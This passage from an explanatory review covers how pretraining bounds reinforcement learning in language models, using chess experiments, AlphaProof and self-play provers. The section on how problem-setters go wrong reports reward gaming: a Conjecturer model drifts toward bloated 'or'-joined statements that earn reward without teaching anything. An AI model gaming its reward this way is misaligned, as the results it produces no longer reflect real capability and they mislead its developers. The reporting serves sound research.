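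Most importantly, the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, which rules out new ones from the start. It shows that coverage can widen without RL inventing anything, but it can't show that RL never invents a strategy. A real model might assemble parts into a strategy that isn't on the list.

### Changing the amount of pretraining

Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether the starting model sets the ceiling, by varying the pretraining of their chess-puzzle models and keeping the RL recipe fixed. They fitted ScaleRL's S-curve to ten runs of a 20-million-parameter model, each starting from a checkpoint with a different amount of pretraining. The fitted asymptotes ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, so even unlimited RL with this recipe would leave the least pretrained model at about a quarter of the best one's pass rate.

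In a linear fit, pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation among the ten asymptotes. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts moves in human games it hasn't seen. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.73, so several runs were out of order, and the linear fit is good largely because the best and worst runs are far apart. The amount of pretraining data per parameter explained 80% of the variation. At a fixed network size, more data and lower loss go together, so these ten runs, all of one size, can't show whether the data or the loss matters.

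Estimating a ceiling for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run. The asymptotes also come from only one recipe and one kind of problem. A better recipe might raise all of them, or help the weak starting models most.

In the same study, Shen and colleagues also pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on math-heavy text, as a check outside chess. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same further training and RL. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher pass rates at a given amount of RL compute, and those that had seen more text also improved faster, so RL did not close the lead that models got from a better start. However, they fitted straight lines to these runs, so the results describe the level and speed of improvement, not a ceiling.

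Fitted ceilings also depend on the starting model when the later training isn't RL. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers. The model had to name the next step of a logical proof without writing out any reasoning. The paper measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. Each time the model reached 98% accuracy, the maximum lookahead increased.

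They fitted the lookahead L reached with training compute C by

L = Lmax · (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k)),

where Lmax is the ceiling, and C₀ and k set the speed and shape of the rise. For three models from the Pythia family, which all learned from the same text, the ceiling rose with size: 51 for 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. Qwen3-0.6B had a fitted ceiling of 324, although it has less than a quarter of the largest Pythia model's parameters. When Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen network from random weights, the ceiling was about 120.

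That last comparison keeps the architecture fixed, so it isolates the effect of pretraining better than the comparison between Qwen and Pythia. But the learning rate and batch size differed, because Huang and colleagues tuned them separately for each start. The compute figures also leave out the original pretraining, so they don't show that pretraining reached a given lookahead with the least total compute.

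A fitted ceiling is more reliable when the run came close to it. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a lookahead of 75, or 91% of its fitted limit. A curve with a ceiling, fitted to the first 70% of its stages, predicted the rest with an average error below one step, compared with 16 steps for a power law, which has no ceiling. For pretrained Qwen, the errors were 17 steps with a ceiling and 24 without, so its ceiling is much less certain. None of these limits applies directly to reasoning models, which can write down intermediate steps and so don't have to look as far ahead at once.

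### From one model generation to the next

Developers can replace the starting model, so a ceiling that holds for one run doesn't have to hold for the next generation. For example, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, FrontierMath, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

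The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, down from 50 in the original, and the revision addressed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. If a similar share of Tier 4 problems had errors, a model that could solve every valid problem would still have scored at least about 58% on the original set, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise from 5%.

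It is much harder to say which part of development produced the FrontierMath gain, and no published evidence shows how much came from pretraining and how much from RL. Li and colleagues warn that a higher score can come from a higher ceiling, more efficient training or a change in how the test is run. Between July 2025 and September 2026, developers could change the pretrained model, the RL recipe, the training problems and the amount of test-time compute, any of which can raise a score.

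## Chess taught to language models: a direct comparison

In chess, unlike in the FrontierMath comparison, an experimenter can keep the rules and even the test positions fixed and change only the learner. Self-play agents already play chess at a superhuman level, so if a language model stalls far below that level, the cause must be the network, the training method, the amount of training or the starting model.

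### A plateau at 25–30% of puzzles

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied RL with verifiable rewards to the general-purpose language models Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took positions from puzzles on the chess site Lichess, each of which has only one winning line of play. The prompt gave the board as a line of text and listed the legal moves. The model generated eight responses per position, each with written reasoning followed by a move.

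The experiments compared two rewards. The sparse reward is 1 if the move matches the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The dense reward comes from a separate chess network with 270 million parameters, which estimates the probability of winning after the chosen move. When all eight of the model's answers to a puzzle are wrong, they all get a sparse reward of 0, so the model learns nothing. With the dense reward, a wrong move that leaves a 60% chance of winning gets a higher reward than one that leaves 20%, so the model can still learn.

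Hwang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 other puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. Sparse rewards failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama. Dense rewards generally worked better, and also beat supervised fine-tuning on the correct moves. But every model levelled off at or below about 25–30%, while Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60–80%. They conclude that the models lacked chess knowledge from pretraining, and that RL alone may not be able to supply it.

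Scoring whole puzzles makes the models look weaker than they are on single moves. If a solution takes two moves and the model finds each one 52% of the time, it solves 27% of such puzzles.

The sparse reward's failure is also hard to explain. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, and the prompt listed them. Eight random picks from a list of 30 include the solution 24% of the time, so even a model with no chess knowledge would have earned some rewards. Hwang and colleagues print one sample answer from the sparse-reward Llama model, and it soon turns into a string of unrelated words. This is only one sample, but it suggests that training had become unstable. If so, the sparse runs are weak evidence of what a model can learn from a binary reward.

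Supervised training gives a cleaner comparison of the two kinds of feedback. DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* trained networks of 9 million parameters on 40 million examples labelled by Stockfish. The network trained to predict the best move played about 250 Elo points worse than the networks trained to estimate winning chances. Unlike those estimates, a best-move label doesn't show how much worse the other moves are.

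Hwang and colleagues also tried rewarding a move by its rank among the legal moves instead of its winning probability. Qwen learned faster at first and Llama more slowly, but both ended near the same accuracy as before. The plateau therefore doesn't seem to come from how they scaled the dense reward.

### Other learners on the same puzzles

To show how far the models fell short, Hwang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 66.5% for models rated 1,800. The figure comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, where it is the score of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model rated 1,755 against other programs on Lichess, and not a human score. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a general language model could solve more than twice as many of these puzzles as the models did. OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so nobody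 outside the company can tell how many chess games it contained.

| Learner | Parameters | Source of its chess skill | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of Hwang and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | General text, then RL with dense rewards | 25–30% |
| AlphaZero, most probable move | 27.6 million | Self-play | 56.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | General text | 66.5% |
| DeepMind's smallest transformer | 9 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 88.9% |
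| DeepMind's largest transformer | 270 million | Stockfish's evaluations | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 27.6 million | Self-play | 95.6% |

The three models in the RL experiment were also transformers, and the smallest had over 300 times as many parameters as the 9-million-parameter network that solved 88.9%, so neither architecture nor parameter count can explain a plateau at 25–30%.

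DeepMind trained its transformers on positions from 10 million human games, evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single machine about 8,900 days. The transformer estimates the winning chances after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without searching the opponent's replies. The largest version, which Hwang and colleagues used to compute their dense reward, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

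Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in training, so memorization can't explain much of the puzzle score. But the transformer can play without search because it was trained on labels that Stockfish produced by searching. The result shows that a transformer can store much of what a search finds, but it leaves open whether one could discover those moves from rewards.

These transformers receive a board in a fixed format and return a value. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether a model that reads and writes ordinary text can follow a game, using two small GPT models of 25 and 50 million parameters. Both started from random weights and learned only to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its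 games against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at roughly 1,300 Elo.

Karvonen then trained simple classifiers to read the position from the network's internal activations. The classifiers identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% when the network had random weights. To check that the model used this information, Karvonen erased a piece from the activations and left the text unchanged. The share of the model's moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 41% to 92%.

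A model trained on human games can also play below its ability. When games began with 20 random moves, the 50-million-parameter model won only 17% of them against the same Stockfish setting. Karvonen computed the average difference between the model's activations in games by strong and weak players, and adding this difference to those activations raised the win rate to 43%. Karvonen suggests that a disordered position looks like a game between beginners, so the model predicts beginners' moves. RL rewards winning moves regardless of who would have played them, so it could bring out this kind of ability if the model has it.

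### Missing knowledge or a short run?

Hwang and colleagues support their diagnosis with two tests of chess knowledge. In the first, a model read a position and up to five moves and had to write out the resulting position. All six models scored 0.0%. The test is strict because one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each of the 64 squares right 90% of the time, independently, would write a correct board about once in 850 attempts. In the second test, the model chose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions scored 52–54%, barely better than guessing. The base versions scored 13–43%, which is below chance, so some of their errors probably came from badly formatted answers.

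The models learned nothing useful when the prompt left out the list of legal moves. They also learned much less when it had them write moves as a pair of squares, such as g1f3, instead of in the notation common in chess books, such as Nf3. The rules and puzzles stayed the same, so the relevant difference was probably how familiar the models were with each notation from pretraining.

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on about 1,000 worked explanations from OpenAI's o3 before RL. The models then wrote more thorough analyses, but Qwen reached about the same plateau and Llama did worse. A lack of examples of good reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the plateau, although 1,000 positions cover only a small part of chess.

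None of these experiments varied how much chess a model knew before an otherwise identical RL run, and none varied the length of the run. Each run had 150 steps and went through the 19,200 training positions once. Khatri and colleagues usually exclude about that many early steps from their fits, so the plateau could be a slow stretch near the start. Models from two families plateaued in the same range, which is some evidence for a common limit, but the short training recipe they shared could also explain it.

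Shen and colleagues ran the missing experiment and found that better-pretrained chess models reached higher levels after the same RL. Their reward was even sparser than the one that failed for Hwang and colleagues. It was 1 if the model played the entire solution correctly and 0 after a single wrong move. Before moving, the model wrote out possible continuations using only chess moves. RL still raised the pass rate in all their runs. A binary reward can therefore teach chess puzzles to a model that already plays chess, even one with 20 million parameters.

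In their experiments with the 20-million-parameter model, the best split of a small compute budget gave only 5% to RL and most of the rest to pretraining. The RL share rose to 32% at larger budgets. If large language models behave similarly, one with as little chess knowledge as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 would gain more from training on records of chess games than from a longer RL run.

The comparison between the two studies is less controlled than the one within Shen and colleagues' study. They trained for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, used a vocabulary of only 81 symbols and first taught the models a format for their analysis. Any of these could have helped the sparse reward work.

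On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced some wrong moves that the model already favoured. This helps explain why the larger models' success rate within 16 attempts hardly rose. After RL, the models considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

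Another way to test the diagnosis is to count how often a model finds the right move in several attempts, since RL can only reinforce moves that the model tries. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) compares RedPajama 3B, a general language model, with ChessGPT-Base, the same model after further training on chess games and websites. The test used positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. With one attempt, RedPajama found a correct move in 1.2% of positions and ChessGPT-Base in 28%. With ten attempts, the figures were 2.0% and 59%. Tang did not apply RL to either model, but RL would have far more correct moves to reinforce with ChessGPT-Base.

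The choice of chess data also affects the results. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of chess data before RL. Training it to directly name the best move led to the strongest play, but after RL its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves led to similar strength, more stable RL and reasoning that matched the chosen move. Some measurements made before RL, such as the model's hallucination rate, predicted how well it would play afterwards.

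These results support the explanation that missing chess knowledge held the models back, but only a longer run from the same starting point could show whether 25–30% was their limit.

### C1 and the limits of puzzle training

Later systems added chess knowledge before or alongside the final stage of training. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) introduced one of them, C1, a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. C1 learned from puzzles and from explanations distilled from a stronger language model, then went through RL with a binary reward for matching Stockfish's best move. Tang reports that its first move was correct in 48.1% of puzzles on average. The 25–30% above required the whole solution, so the two figures can't be compared.

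C1's skill at puzzles did not carry over to complete games. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), C1 lost all 32 games it played against engines of varying strength. Its first choice avoided serious mistakes, meaning moves that lower the expected score by at least 10 percentage points, in 43% of puzzle positions and 39% of ordinary ones. The four other models tested all did better on ordinary positions, which usually allow more than one good move, than on puzzles.

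Puzzle scores can also rise without anything like reasoning. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that reads a position and writes a move without any analysis. After training on 13.3 million puzzle positions with their solutions, it solved 72% of the checkmate puzzles, compared with 16% for ChessGPT-Base. A version also trained on some game positions beat C1 on puzzles of 20 types. Tang concludes that pattern-matching explains most of the high scores of chess-trained language models.

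A second KinGPT, trained on Stockfish's best moves in complete games, solved only 2% of the puzzles and wrote a legal move in just 28% of positions. Tang takes this as a sign of how much the training positions matter, but the two models' positions differed in number as well as kind. The second model had 54,681, about 240 times fewer than the puzzle model. If a position and its move take up roughly 70 characters, it was trained on each one about 6,500 times, compared with about 500 times for the puzzle model, so it may have memorised them. In DeepMind's experiments, larger networks overfitted even with 10,000 games.

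### QUEEN: a language model connected to a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a system with 4 billion parameters and a rating of 2,697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730. Most of its chess skill comes from a Leela Chess Zero network with 240 million parameters, which processes the board position. Added connections let every second layer of a general language model use what Leela's layers compute about the position. During the first stage of training, both networks stay fixed and only the connections and a few new symbols change.

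In the first stage, Bhaskar and colleagues taught the model to interpret Leela's activations by asking it questions that a program can answer. The questions started with which piece stands on a square, moved on to legal moves and captures, and ended with positions several moves ahead. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote for up to 15,000 positions, after removing explanations with mistakes or illegal moves. After this training, the model's rating was 1,782.

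QUEEN improves further through a loop modelled on AlphaZero's. The model explains a position and proposes three moves, then explains the position after each of them. If all three proposals are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst. Another language model combines the explanations into one, and the training program discards the result if its main line contains an illegal move or one that Stockfish rates below the original. QUEEN then learns to write the improved explanation directly. After seven rounds, its rating had risen by 915 points.

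The rating fell in one round, from 2,539 to 2,434. Each rating is based on only 32 games and has a standard error of around 60 points, so the drop may be due to chance, but the total gain is far too large to explain that way.

Removing parts of the system shows which ones its skill depended on. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the model lost every game after the first fine-tuning, and the share of puzzles in which it made no mistake on the first move fell from 74% to 10%. The list contained the same information as the board, so the language model was missing Leela's learned representation of the position. Leaving out the question-and-answer stage did as much damage. But the explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol were replaceable, since a version that began with explanations generated from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation rules was stronger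 after each of the first four stages.

Bhaskar and colleagues also argue that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela, because the two chose different moves in 54% of positions with at least five nearly equal options. But in those positions QUEEN can choose a different move without playing much worse, so positions with a single good move would better test how far it depends on Leela. QUEEN is still weaker than Leela, so nothing yet shows that the loop can make it stronger than the network it reads from.

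On the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol earned a rating of 2,071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 2,201. Neither was connected to a chess network, so language models can play much better than Hwang and colleagues' small models without that help. The developers haven't published how much chess these models saw in training, so we can't tell from the ratings whether RL or pretraining accounts for the difference.

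### How much chess each learner saw

An RL run by Hwang and colleagues took four GPUs about 14 hours, or about 56 GPU-hours. The small self-play chess system described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* used 480 GPU-hours, and KataGo's first run in Go used up to about 13,700. The GPUs differed, so the comparison is rough.

The difference in experience is much larger. With 128 positions per step and eight answers to each, a language model tried 153,600 moves in 150 steps. The AlphaZero version in the table trained on 44 million games. At 50 positions per game, that is 2.2 billion positions, about 14,000 times the number of moves the language model tried. A tree search chose each move in AlphaZero's self-play games.

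AlphaZero probably used thousands of times as much compute as the language model to generate its training data, even though each of the language model's answers probably takes more compute than one AlphaZero search. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations to write 300 tokens. A 400-simulation search with AlphaZero's network needs about 1.4 trillion, assuming each parameter is used once on every square.

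This gap is too large for us to compare the plateaus. At the same 50 positions per game, 153,600 moves would give a self-play agent only about 3,000 games, so it would probably still be playing almost at random. The language models had a denser signal than a game result, because the chess network scored every move they tried. But training that network took 10 million steps of 4,096 labelled moves each, about 270,000 times as many moves as a language model tried during its RL run.

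## AlphaProof and self-play provers: making problems at the right difficulty

A chess agent that trains by self-play keeps getting informative games because its opponent improves whenever it does. Mathematics problems don't get harder as a model improves, so the model can outgrow them. Several research groups have therefore tried to give language models something like an improving opponent by generating new problems as the models get stronger.

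### How often a problem gives a signal

In verifiable-reward RL, a group of answers to one problem changes the weights only if some answers are right and others wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p and writes 16 answers, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

The size of the update also depends on the mixture. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that in GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which equals 0.5 when 8 of 16 answers are right and 0.24 when only one is. The last column of the table averages this standard deviation over all possible groups.

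| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average factor, relative to a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 8% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A problem that a prover always solves provides no training signal, just like one it never solves. Moving from a 1% to a 99% success rate takes about 1,600 Elo points, so a fixed problem is useful over a smaller range than the 1,860 points between random and perfect play on the 9×9 Hex board.

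A model can have an average pass rate of 50% and still get little training signal. If it solves half its problems 99.9% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of its groups of answers contain both successes and failures. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore measures the share of problems whose answers earn different rewards. Skipping problems whose answers all earn the same reward, as ScaleRL does, saves compute but doesn't make the unsolved ones easier. Sampling more answers helps, but at a success rate of 0.1% it takes about 690 answers to have an even chance of at least one success.

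*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts but did learn from a set of 1,000. The suggested cause is groups with identical rewards, which provide no learning signal, but the paper does not report how common such groups were.

### AlphaProof's supply of problems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to mathematical proof. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. It builds each proof from tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved, for example by splitting a claim into two cases. Lean determines which tactics are valid and when the proof is complete, as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and when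 the game is over.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current state of a proof as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean. Because the number of possible tactics is unlimited, the search samples some from the network and draws more where a proof looks promising. When a tactic splits a claim into parts, every part must be proved, so the search favours the one that looks hardest.

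Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof starts from a pretrained model. Before reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a public library of Lean proofs written by people.

Self-play in chess reaches every position from a single starting one, but proving has no such starting point, so DeepMind had to supply the statements. A version of its Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, 60% of its translations were correct. Incorrect translations can still be useful because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. It can earn a reward for disproving a false statement, whereas a system that only tried to prove statements would get none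 from it.

Producing these statements took about 100,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day. That is more than the main RL run, which took about 80,000. In a board game, by contrast, self-play produces new positions as the agent plays.

A program called the matchmaker selects the statements AlphaProof works on. It gives priority to new statements and those with a mixture of recent successes and failures, and lower priority to those AlphaProof repeatedly proves or repeatedly fails on. It drops statements that AlphaProof has disproved. After a failure, it allows a larger search on the next attempt, up to a limit. This selection matters because the network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero also learns from lost games because its search provides a training target for every move.

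By the end of the main training run, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of its 80 million statements. Even a set that large can start to run out, although AlphaProof's scores on unseen problems improved throughout training.

### Search and training on a single problem

During the main run, AlphaProof needed less and less search to reach a given score. The final agent solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations per problem, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Additional search could not replace training for these early agents, although in Hex it could do so over a wide range.

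For the hardest problems, DeepMind used test-time RL, which continues training on variants of a single target problem. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, then uses the most promising ones as starting points for more. After up to 15 rounds, this produces hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof trains on these and the target together and stops when it proves the target or runs out of compute.

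The table shows results for 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average compute per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of test-time RL | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of test-time RL | 58.3% | 56.1% |

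Hubert and colleagues argue that test-time RL solves problems that more search alone can't. The scores aren't enough to establish this, because the longest search used one hundredth of the compute of the shorter test-time RL run. On the IMO problems, search gained about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would have reached about 52% at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, in each case about 2 points below the test-time RL result. The gains from search might have leveled off well before then, which only a longer search could show.

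At 500 TPU-days per problem, the 258 IMO problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main RL run. Much of that compute was used to update the network's weights, so the usual distinction between training and test-time compute is hard to apply.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after people had translated them into Lean. Each took two to three days of test-time RL. With a geometry problem solved by another DeepMind system, the total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, which was also AlphaProof's weakest subject on past IMO problems. With the largest compute budget, it solved 20% of those in combinatorics, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The translation model was also worst at combinatorics, translating only a third of the problems correctly, so a shortage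 of good training problems may have contributed. Combinatorics may also be harder to prove in Lean.

Later provers have scored higher than AlphaProof. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* counts Seed-Prover 1.5 and Hilbert among the strongest, and notes that such systems rely on elaborate test-time strategies that coordinate many model calls.

### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the problems

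AlphaProof's problems originally came from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead had a single language model set and solve its own tasks. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because setting and solving tasks are different roles, although no game is involved.

Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver usually gets two of these and has to work out the third, but when the program is missing, it gets several input-output pairs and a description. Before a task is accepted, Python runs the program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. Python also checks the solver's answer. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

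To reward useful difficulty, the proposer gets nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. For any other task, its reward is one minus the solver's success rate. If the solver makes n attempts and succeeds at each with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver has about a 26% chance of success on each attempt. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that are somewhat hard for the current solver, and it has to make harder ones as the solver improves.

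Training on self-made tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems scored 48.6, but it started from a general version of the same model family. When Zhao and colleagues started from that version too, their method reached 46.8, so with the same starting model, self-made tasks were nearly as good as 57,000 human-made problems.

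Larger models gained more. The model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, the one with 7 billion by 10.2 and the one with 14 billion by 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps while the others kept improving. Its size may have limited it, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a different training recipe would improve it further.

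Training the proposer mattered less than showing it past tasks as examples. When only the solver learned, the general model's average score fell by 1.4 points. When the proposer didn't see past tasks, the score fell by 3 points, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied. Much of the benefit seems to come from a large supply of varied, checkable tasks, even if the proposer doesn't learn to set better ones.

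Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined how Absolute Zero changes during training. Its tasks got harder, as intended. The researchers then changed the proposer's reward to favour tasks with a 50% success rate, where GRPO's updates are largest, and accuracy fell by 2%. One reason may be that this target suits GRPO, which compares answers only within a single problem, better than it suits Absolute Zero's algorithm. Absolute Zero subtracts an average over all tasks of the same kind, so the solver can learn even from a task on which every attempt has the same result.

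### How a problem-setter goes wrong

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent can't change the rules or make the board harder to read, so it can make the game harder only by choosing better moves, which the learner also needs to know. KataGo's weaknesses show that self-play can leave gaps when both players share a blind spot, but every game still has a valid result and rewards playing to win.

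A problem-setter has more freedom. It earns its reward when the solver succeeds some of the time, whether or not the solver learns anything useful from the problem. A problem that is badly worded or has many unnecessary conditions can produce the same success rate as an interesting one.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* shows this happening in a long run. Its problem-setter, the Conjecturer, writes Lean statements for a Solver to prove. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on the Solver's success rate, it drifted towards long conclusions made of many claims joined by "or". Such statements eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times their usual length. The Conjecturer produced far more solvable problems than the full system did, but they helped the Solver less with its target problems.

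In other systems, invalid or repeated questions cause the damage. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) compares two methods over ten rounds of self-generated training. The model trained with R-Zero, an earlier method, ended 11.57 points below the starting model. The one trained with R-Quest, which rejects invalid questions and detects reworded versions of the same mathematical task, ended 5.75 points above it. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related failure, "Diversity Illusion", in which the questions look varied but keep exercising the same skills.

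Checking which tasks enter training may matter more than refining the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks in two settings. The solver predicted the output of Python programs in one and of programs in a small invented language in the other, so that familiarity from pretraining could not explain the results. Whenever the experimenters removed the check on tasks, performance collapsed and didn't recover, whatever the rewards.

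A more accurate reward for the proposer could even make the collapse faster if the solver's reward did not depend on the true answer. One possible explanation is that the proposer then learns to generate tasks the solver gets wrong, while the solver's reward reinforces those wrong answers. Absolute Zero avoids this combination because Python checks both the tasks and the answers.

AlphaProof instead limits drift by keeping the model that writes its variants fixed during test-time RL, so that model can't adapt to exploit a reward. But a fixed problem-setter can fall behind an improving solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* tested this by freezing the Conjecturer. The supply of useful problems shrank as the Solver mastered what the Conjecturer could produce. The run finished below the version whose Conjecturer had drifted, but above ordinary RL.

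### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* adds a third role, the Guide, to keep the Conjecturer learning without drifting. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. The targets are the 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level, that remained after filters removed those that were easy or appeared false.

In each round, the Solver attempts every target eight times. For each target still unsolved, the Conjecturer writes one simpler, related statement, which the Solver also attempts eight times. Lean checks the proofs. The Conjecturer gets no reward for a statement the Solver never proves, or for one among the easiest 30% in the batch. For the rest, the difficulty reward is one minus the Solver's success rate.

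The Guide then scores the statement on its relevance to the target, whether it contains unnecessary assumptions and how complicated its conclusion is. A statement with a very complicated conclusion gets zero. The training program multiplies the Guide's score by the difficulty reward, so the Conjecturer has to do well on both. The Guide is trained only briefly, before the run, to format its scores.

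One target was a problem about the sides of a triangle. By round 195, the full system was writing a version in which the sides had a fixed order, a case needed to prove the target. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote a convoluted set of alternatives from the same target.

The Solver's training method also affects the Conjecturer. With CISPO, the loss that ScaleRL adopted, the Solver's answers quickly became so uniform that it solved a problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning. The system then did no better than CISPO without any generated problems. The main run instead trained the Solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time, which kept its answers varied enough for the Conjecturer to learn.

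### Higher ceiling or faster learning

The main run lasted about 200 rounds and generated more than 6 billion tokens. The saturating curve fitted to the cumulative share of targets solved levels off at 67.1%, 7% above the asymptote for the best ordinary RL method. That asymptote is therefore about 60% if the difference is in percentage points, or 63% if it is relative. The run with generated problems passed the ordinary RL asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds, so the evidence for a higher ceiling doesn't depend on extrapolation alone.

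Both runs used the same starting model and trained the Solver the same way, so this is good evidence that ordinary RL had reached a recipe ceiling. The Guide's own contribution is less certain. Without it, the fitted asymptote was 65.5%, only 1.6 points lower, and refitting the main curve to random halves of its data moved its asymptote by about 1.1%. However, the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, which is better evidence that the Guide helped than the fitted difference is.

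The measure favours long runs because a target stays counted as solved after a single success, even if the Solver never proves it again. After 200 rounds, the Solver has had about 1,600 attempts at each target. This weakens the comparison with a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which solved fewer targets than the 7-billion-parameter model but had only four attempts at each. Still, repeated attempts don't explain the whole gain. Sampling from the original model without training solved fewer targets, and the Solver's success rate within eight attempts rose steadily during the run.

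Ordinary RL left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. The run with generated problems solved nearly 10% of these, or about 130, after 8 million attempts. But this comparison makes the ordinary run look worse than it is, because it includes only problems that run failed, and a second ordinary run would probably solve some of them by chance. Measuring how many of the 130 depended on the generated problems would require repeated runs with equal compute.

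Some of the remaining targets may also be impossible to prove. The filters for false statements relied partly on a language model's judgement, so a few false statements may remain. AlphaProof could detect some of these by disproving them. Without such a check, the 67.1% asymptote reflects both the Solver's limits and any errors in the problem set.

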